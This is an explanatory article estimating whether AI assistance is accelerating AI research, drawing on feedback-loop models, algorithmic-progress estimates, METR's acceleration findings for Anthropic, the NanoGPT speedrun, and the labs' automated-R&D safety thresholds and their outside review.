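Suppose staff and chips stay fixed, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling requires twice as much work as the one before.

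| Strength of the loop | Research effort after each doubling | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 0.56 | 1.47 times as much | 6, 8, 11, 15 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

At a loop strength of 0.56, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows down if chips and staff stay fixed. Labs keep adding both, so their progress can speed up even when the loop is this weak. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast therefore doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and adds that a lab could pass the critical point before any acceleration became visible. It also finds that if labs share improvements, the industry as a whole can pass that point even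 when no single lab has.

### How strong the loop is now

In a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Models trained with 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, and the team assumed that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would do the same. One more point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

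The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI has since quadrupled researchers' output, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026, the gain is about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop would then be around 0.56, as in the second row of the table above.

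That is probably too high, since the staff's estimate was generous and researchers are only one input to research. If we use Kwa's overall speedup of 1.77 instead, the gain is 3.6 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be about four times as strong to sustain itself, or about seven times as strong with a compute exponent of two-thirds. These figures are closer to the claim in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post by the futurist Ramez Naam, that the loop must become roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two estimates could come from whether one counts a researcher's gain or a lab's.

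The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms and research effort have been growing. Cunningham and colleagues took their growth rate for algorithms from a 2024 paper, but they mention a newer estimate of tenfold a year. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent they observed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The economist Noah Smith writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

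An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first eight points raised output by 3.3 per cent each and the last eight by 15 per cent each, output would still rise fourfold in total and the average would still be 9 per cent, but the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Most of the growth in Anthropic's code came after the end of 2025, which fits their view.

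Naam's case for a weak loop rests partly on OpenAI's records of its agents' work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that between January and July 2026 they could do tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. At the same success rate, Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks on METR's coding benchmark. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of real research. But agents that need help can still speed people up, and OpenAI has since reported that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR's data on unreleased models, published two months later, are evidence against this view.

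Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle factor, the effect of capability on research effort. Earlier research implies that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more agents. Under the same spending rule, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running agents. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, agents would have to take at least half of the budget. Labs don't publish this share, though it would be one of the most useful numbers they could release. It is probably still well below half, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how fast it can change.

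### What full automation would change

Once AI can do all of the research, the feedback loop suddenly gets stronger, because better algorithms then let a lab run more automated researchers on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It therefore concludes that the loop would overcome the growing difficulty of research and that AI progress would accelerate even with fixed computing power.

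If the compute exponent is two-thirds, doubling the number of automated researchers on fixed chips raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill estimate that this cuts the effective return to about a third, below the level needed for an explosion. The two results differ mainly on how much a lab can learn without running more experiments, so Ho and Whitfill ask for trials that randomly vary teams' compute budgets.

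An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose a training run has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the model instead of the researcher. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, chip code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, with AI making quick gains where results are easy to check, such as in running models more cheaply. Gains should come more slowly where checking is expensive, such as in the basic design of a model.

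The loop can also include money. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build even more capable models. This is already happening, but building data centres takes longer than changing an algorithm.

### How many researchers can work at once

Kwa's uplift describes each researcher working faster. Full automation would mostly add more researchers, which is usually worth less because different teams can make the same discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that the standard models allow for diminishing returns but wrongly assume that each doubling of the number of researchers always speeds progress up by the same proportion. Under that assumption, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a factory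 that builds robots, where no number of additional engineers using today's tools would double productivity in the next ten minutes.

Some of the limit comes from steps that have to happen in order. If a project needs five experiments of three days each, and every experiment depends on the result of the last, it takes fifteen days however many agents work on it. Faster chips would shorten it, but more chips wouldn't. The rest comes from coordination, because agents have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Wen and colleagues' agents had trouble with this when they lacked separate starting directions.

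Trammell uses the term parallelization technology for whatever raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is true.

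He also points out that automated researchers, unlike people, can share code and logs without years of training and can't be hired away to start a competitor. Their judgement might also improve much faster than a person's. At present, though, copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

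In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up to his first post, Naam argues that experiments already show the limit. He finds that more agents get through a large number of problems sooner, but they add much less when the problem is hard, and the gain may level off entirely. He admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time is fixed because a group that works longer also runs into harder problems, which would look like a failure to coordinate. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the useful size of a group can grow.

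## Whether algorithmic progress has become faster

If AI is speeding up research, labs should be finding better training methods faster than they used to. Researchers can look for this in the finished models, without relying on the labs' logs or staff self-reports. But they first need to know the usual rate of progress, and published estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year.

### The yearly fall in compute

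To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance, find how much training compute it took to reach that level at two dates, and work out the yearly gain:

yearly gain = (compute needed earlier / compute needed later)^(1/*t*)

Here *t* is the number of years between the dates. Suppose a model needed 900 units of compute to score 60 on some test, and two years later another model reached 60 with 100 units. The compute needed fell ninefold in two years, so the yearly gain is the square root of nine, or 3. At that rate, the compute needed halves about every seven and a half months.

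Effective compute measures the combined effect of better methods and larger training runs. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the progress between two models as the factor by which compute would have had to increase, using the older methods, to match the newer model. If a lab uses four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

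The measured rate of progress depends on which level of performance researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt 15 popular models in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, now took 44 times less compute, which is a halving every 16 months. The gain would have looked smaller with an easier target, which the old methods could have reached with a little more compute, and enormous with a harder one, for which they might have needed an impossible amount.

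Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one equation to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 instead of relying on a single target:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is the model's size and *D* is the amount of text it learned from. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his colleagues let the effective values of *N* and *D* grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a model from 2023 counts as bigger than a model of the same size from 2015. They then found the growth rates that best fit all the results.

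By this method, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency growing 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The team also found that increases in compute improved language models more than better algorithms did over the period.

### Why the estimates disagree

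Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets researchers compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of about 6 per year, with a plausible range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their level of ability. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This kind of gain is called catch-up progress.

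*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three figures for the rate of algorithmic progress that seem to agree. The first two are Ho and colleagues' 2024 result and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year. The third is from *Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues took the fall in AI prices and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
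|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for the first, main stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| *Price of Progress*, 2025 | Price of open models, after removing cheaper hardware | About 3 times |
| Amodei, 2025 | A personal guess | About 4 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given level across many benchmarks | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training compute of the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

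The figures of 3 and 60 in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show an acceleration from one to the other. The MIRI figure covers later years, but it also includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure leaves this out. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before answering, so they can reach a given score with less training compute but more compute per answer. An estimate that counts only training compute treats the whole reduction as algorithmic progress. Developers may also have tuned later models towards popular benchmarks, or trained them on text that contains the answers.

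Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. If a lab pays mathematicians to write better training problems, its models improve for the same compute, but the improvement comes from spending on experts. AI may also have helped, for example by filtering the data, but the yearly gain doesn't show how much.

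### Gains that grow with scale

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained models with older and newer methods to measure how much compute each innovation saved. In small models, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, whereas a halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would compound to a factor of about 90,000. They explain the difference by showing that some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones.

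They attribute 72 per cent of the gain at 2023 scale to the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The percentage is on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain were 10,000-fold, the Transformer would account for a factor of about 760. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements. A single good year at a lab would then be poor evidence that research had sped up, because the lab might have made one of the rare discoveries.

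Cunningham and colleagues show how gains that depend on scale can mislead. Researchers usually write capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and calculate *A* as whatever compute doesn't explain. Economists measure technological progress in the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. But suppose that the true relationship is

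*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

so that better algorithms help only a lab with enough compute to use them. If *A* is 1,000 and *T* is 100, capability is 10,000. When the lab buys ten times as much compute, capability rises to 1,000,000. The usual calculation would credit the lab with a tenfold improvement in its algorithms, although nobody there had discovered anything. If AI then doubled *A* to 2,000, capability wouldn't change until the lab bought more chips.

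This is an extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues offer another interpretation of Gundlach's result. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and were looking for them. If chips became scarce, researchers might instead look for improvements that help at a fixed size.

### What a speedup would look like

Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and AI makes research run 1.5 times as fast. A normal year's progress then takes eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, each year.

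| Research speed (normal = 1) | Yearly gain | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 7.6 months |
| 1.3 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 5.0 months |
| 2 | 9.0 times | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 27 times | 2.5 months |

A gain of 5.2 times falls within Ho and colleagues' 2024 interval for the period before coding agents existed, and well within their 2025 range of 1 to 50. If someone measured that gain next year, we couldn't tell from that number alone whether research had become faster.

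A change is easier to detect than this suggests, because some errors cancel out. A method that overstates progress by the same proportion every year, on a logarithmic scale, still gives the right ratio between two years. But a short period contains few models. By Cunningham and colleagues' rule of thumb, a threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Research at 1.5 times the normal speed would add another 3 to 4 points after a year. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, a score of 136.6 with a 90 per cent interval of 133.0 to 138.0, which is wider than that difference. Several models over a year or two would show the change more clearly than one model.

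Ho and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method can detect rapid accelerations. But they tested the simple case in which progress speeds up on a single date, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. AI's help with research has grown with each model, so we should expect a gradual acceleration, which is harder to distinguish from a run of good models.

### The change in 2024

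The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which describes scores from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in the rate of improvement at 90 per cent and reports a similar change in METR's time horizons later in 2024.

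Coding agents can't have caused the break, because they hardly existed at the time. Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code ten months later, and in METR's trial, AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the break came at least 18 months before coding tools were much use to researchers. He doubts that anyone at a lab worked faster with AI before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Even if the tools became useful half a year earlier than he thinks, the break would still have come first.

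The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Labs train them with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible trends by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. On three of four measures, progress had become faster than a single straight line would suggest. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best predictions. This fits the discovery of a better kind of model more closely than a general speedup in research. However, the slower line, for models without reasoning, may exaggerate the contrast because labs moved their effort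 to reasoning models.

Popst suspects that the faster growth is temporary, because labs started reinforcement learning from a very low base. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 unit of a lab's 100-unit training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the total to only 109, and another tenfold increase raises it to 199. A third would raise it to 1,099, so the lab would need a much larger budget to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster growth in task length, also doubts that reinforcement learning can keep scaling so quickly for much more than another year.

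Yet the frontier was still rising at about 14 points a year in September 2026. Labs may still have had room to expand reinforcement learning. They may also have found other improvements as its gains shrank, and by 2026 AI could have helped them do so. Either explanation is consistent with a straight line on the index.

A point on the index may also represent a larger gain in capability at some levels than at others. *General capability*, a critique of such measures, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the spacing between scores, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. The benefit to people using the AI models may have grown by more or less than that.

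### Faster progress at Anthropic

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend on an index of capability tests. *Over eight months of progress in two* reported that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but gave no details. The post also roughly compared the jump with time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. If these had sped up in proportion to the index, they would have been doubling every one to two months, but since 2024 they seem to have doubled about every three to four. Some of the jump may therefore be specific to the tests in the index.

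If a company gains 15 points at once and then returns to its old pace, it stays 15 points ahead of where it would have been but doesn't get further ahead. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump of this kind, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

METR was able to include those models in its investigation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. According to Infobae, including them raised the estimated acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the index from the 1.7 times given in the company's Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9 times. In absolute terms, Anthropic's models gained as much in one year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown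 Calls*.

This is the best evidence so far that progress at a frontier lab has become faster since agents came into wide use, and its timing fits AI assistance far better than that of the 2024 break. But METR's broader judgement, which also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, is that the true speedup could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. Some METR staff disagree about how to interpret the data.

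Infobae lists two reasons why METR's figure may be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves performance on such tasks most readily. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25 per cent faster, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic was arguably catching up for part of the later period. From September 2024 to April 2025, every new record on Epoch AI's list of reasoning models came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what its rivals have shown to work.

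A fair comparison must also date every model in the same way. If a chart plots older models by release date and the newest by the date their training ended, the recent trend will look too steep. For example, if the newest model finished training three months before its release, a year's progress would appear to have taken nine months, making the pace look a third faster.

The 1.9 figure could also understate the change in research, because it measures growth in scores, which comes from compute as well as research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, 5 from more compute and 5 from better methods. If they now gain 19 and compute still contributes 5, better methods contribute 14, or 2.8 times as much as before. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the additional 9 points, as METR tentatively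 guesses, AI alone has raised the contribution of better methods to about 2.4 times its old level. This makes the close match between METR's result and Kwa's estimate of 1.77 less impressive, because his estimate is for the pace of research alone.

### Other reasons for a change

An acceleration that isn't due to faster growth in training compute could still have causes other than AI. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that working out AI's share of an acceleration requires estimating what other inputs contributed. A lab can hire more researchers, give them more chips for experiments or buy better data. Growth in these inputs at the usual rate helps explain the old trend but can't easily explain a faster one. To explain an acceleration, the inputs would have to grow unusually quickly, or the lab would have to move them to where they help most.

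Anthropic could have moved compute from safety research to capabilities work, for example. METR planned to check how the company divides compute between the two, but according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then.

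Harder problems slow algorithmic progress. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced the history of classical algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers use for jobs such as sorting a list. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms and improved 34 per cent of known families. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits or people had already found the easy improvements.

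If the same is happening in AI research, a steady trend could hide a large contribution from AI. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 3 times to 2 times without AI, but stayed at 3 times with it. AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast, but the chart would still show a straight line.

This reply is reasonable, but it can fit almost any trend. To support it, a lab would need separate evidence that ideas had become harder to find, such as a fall in the average gain per experiment among projects that didn't use AI. More staff and chips could also have offset the slowdown, so a steady trend despite harder problems wouldn't show that AI had offset it.

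Secrecy makes all of these causes harder to separate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier company may keep its best methods and data to itself, or develop tricks that work only with its own models and hardware. Progress could then slow down among outsiders while speeding up inside the lab, and estimates based on open models would show only the slowdown.

### The NanoGPT records

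A public contest avoids some of these problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on standard hardware. Competitors can't win by buying more chips, and the winning code is public. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) recommends such contests for comparing agents' contributions with people's over time.

The training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). Together, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. Over roughly two years, that is a speedup of five to six times a year, close to the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

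The average improvement made training about 4 per cent faster. METR asked two of the most active contributors how much work the records had taken, and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate it. Both approaches gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent gain, including time spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold speedup would have taken around 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's full-time work. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, but counting hours this way could show whether ideas are getting harder to find. If people needed 16 hours for a 1 per cent gain at first and 60 hours later, an unchanged rate of improvement would mean that they were putting in far more effort or getting far more help.

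The speedrun covers a small part of AI research. Its model has about 124 million parameters, while frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues found that an innovation's value can change greatly with scale. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun to complement that work because it tracks what people achieve when the target stays fixed. Some early records probably came from applying known methods, so the yearly gain may overstate how fast researchers were discovering new ones.

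The Decoder reports that agents had made only small contributions to the main record. They have done better on a narrower version that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants can change little except the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network after each step. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect left Codex and Claude Code to work on this version for two weeks in the spring. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, Claude had reduced the number of steps to 2,930, 2 per cent below the human baseline of 2,990.

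The human record had fallen to 2,600 steps by August, when Prime Intellect compared a larger set of models. Fable 5 went from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to that record. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54 per cent. The agents made rapid gains working alone, but they had not yet matched the human record, which people quite possibly set with AI's help.

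METR (2026) also looked for wider signs of faster research in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which gathered public records of new results and highlighted January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might start to show. This approach captures discoveries that people made with AI and those that AI made alone. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

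Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes findings that discoveries of software security holes had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat. Optimizations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run faster, showed no dramatic acceleration. They are the category closest to AI research, and a computer can check them about as easily as it can check a security hole, so the lack of a clear rise counts against the idea that agents had already transformed this kind of work everywhere. But people who find security holes usually report them so they can be fixed, whereas a lab that finds a faster way to train its models has good reason to keep it secret.

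## The labs' formal thresholds and outside review

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards once AI can speed up AI research past a certain point. Each company has to judge whether its latest models have reached that point, and it normally publishes its judgement in a system card or a longer risk report. These judgements are the closest the labs come to saying officially whether AI is speeding up their progress.

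### What counts as enough

Anthropic's threshold below comes from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's levels come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Lab | Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by substitution | Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
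| Anthropic | Automated R&D, by acceleration | AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to speed up further |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
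| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost |

OpenAI's High level is close to a measure of researcher uplift, so a lab could reach it long before AI doubled the pace of progress. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially".

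In Anthropic's example of its doubling, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years, or 81-fold growth, into one. If the lab still only tripled its compute, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. By the formula that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, tripling the pace of algorithmic research requires a researcher uplift of more than 7, compared with 3.5 for doubling it.

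The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if its models used to gain 12 points a year on average but 16 in their fastest stretch, they would now have to gain 32 points a year rather than 24.

### A threshold that keeps changing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. In the February 2026 version, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace.

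In July, Anthropic decided that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI doubled the pace but only made up for a slowdown from other causes. It argues that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's help, the trend may well continue as it is rather than accelerate.

That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says has been hard to define. But it also means that a judgement of "not crossed" doesn't rule out that AI is greatly speeding up research.

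### The February Risk Report

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, as the policy then defined it. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its Risk Report later that month, it argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on its poll of 16 staff.

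In its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence Anthropic presented did not establish this.

Several of METR's objections concern the poll. The poll's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

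Five people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that others had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Because Anthropic only questioned answers that implied higher risk, the follow-up was likely to shift the result toward lower risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure on the participants. One of the five never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

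The survey also had a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have encouraged people to rate the model lower. METR considered this and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as its own 2025 trial had shown.

METR's most important objection on the question of speed is that Anthropic ruled out only full automation. Progress could become dramatically faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic's own policy treats acceleration as a separate way to cross the threshold, so an argument only about whether AI can replace researchers does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

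Anthropic also gave METR private evidence, including results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. This made METR more confident that the risk was low, but not confident enough, so it relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence against full automation, which outside users would probably have noticed, but much weaker evidence about acceleration inside Anthropic, which they couldn't see.

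METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and published a second version of the review that assumed this correction. METR still objected to the argument and to the design of the poll. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it requested no redactions. METR wants to limit this right in future to removing sensitive details.

METR recommended a larger poll with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. It also suggested that Anthropic report measures such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the different inputs to research. These would be more useful for judging acceleration than a better poll, because a poll about replacing a junior researcher doesn't measure acceleration.

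### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

In the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, with the gains concentrated in engineering execution. As a numerical check, Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and fits a trend line to those at the frontier. The line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

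Whether a jump like this looks like a doubling of the pace depends on the period measured. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line, Anthropic's best score rose by about 8 points in two months, which is 3.6 times the old pace. If later models improved at the old rate, the average pace since February would be 1.6 times the old one after eight months and 1.4 times after fourteen. Anthropic therefore needs several more models to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

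*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it was larger than the Opus models and used more compute. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, since it scored only about one point above the old trend line. Opus 5 fits it less well, because it was the first Opus model on the newer, higher trend. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that it scored 162.1 in July, slightly above Fable 5, at half the price. Size alone doesn't explain the jump if a cheaper model can match it a few months later, although developers can use a large model to help train a smaller one.

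Anthropic judged some of these models largely by comparing them with stronger ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5. It found that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. The September card for Opus 5.5 likewise reported no sustained doubling.

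This kind of comparison can rule out substitution, because if Mythos 5 can't replace the staff, a model that is no better can't either. It doesn't work as a test of acceleration, because the pace of progress doesn't depend on one model alone. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by using Mythos 5 in its research, even if Opus 5 is no more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer separate its models and that the company now relies on impressions.

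METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration made it much less clear than it had seemed in April that Anthropic was below its threshold. Anthropic can still reasonably say it hasn't crossed the threshold, because its policy requires double the pace of the fastest earlier period, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. But whether Anthropic has crossed it now depends heavily on which baseline the company chooses.

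The judgement also depends on whether Anthropic counts its unreleased models, which raised METR's estimate. A judgement based only on public models can be several months out of date when progress is speeding up. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed, so Anthropic has reason to count unreleased models.

### OpenAI's judgement on Astra

OpenAI first used the current version of its framework in April 2025, when it judged that o3 and o4-mini were below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reached the same conclusion about the company's much stronger flagship model. The card also rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which required stricter controls even on internal use. OpenAI is evidently willing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when this restricts its own use of the model.

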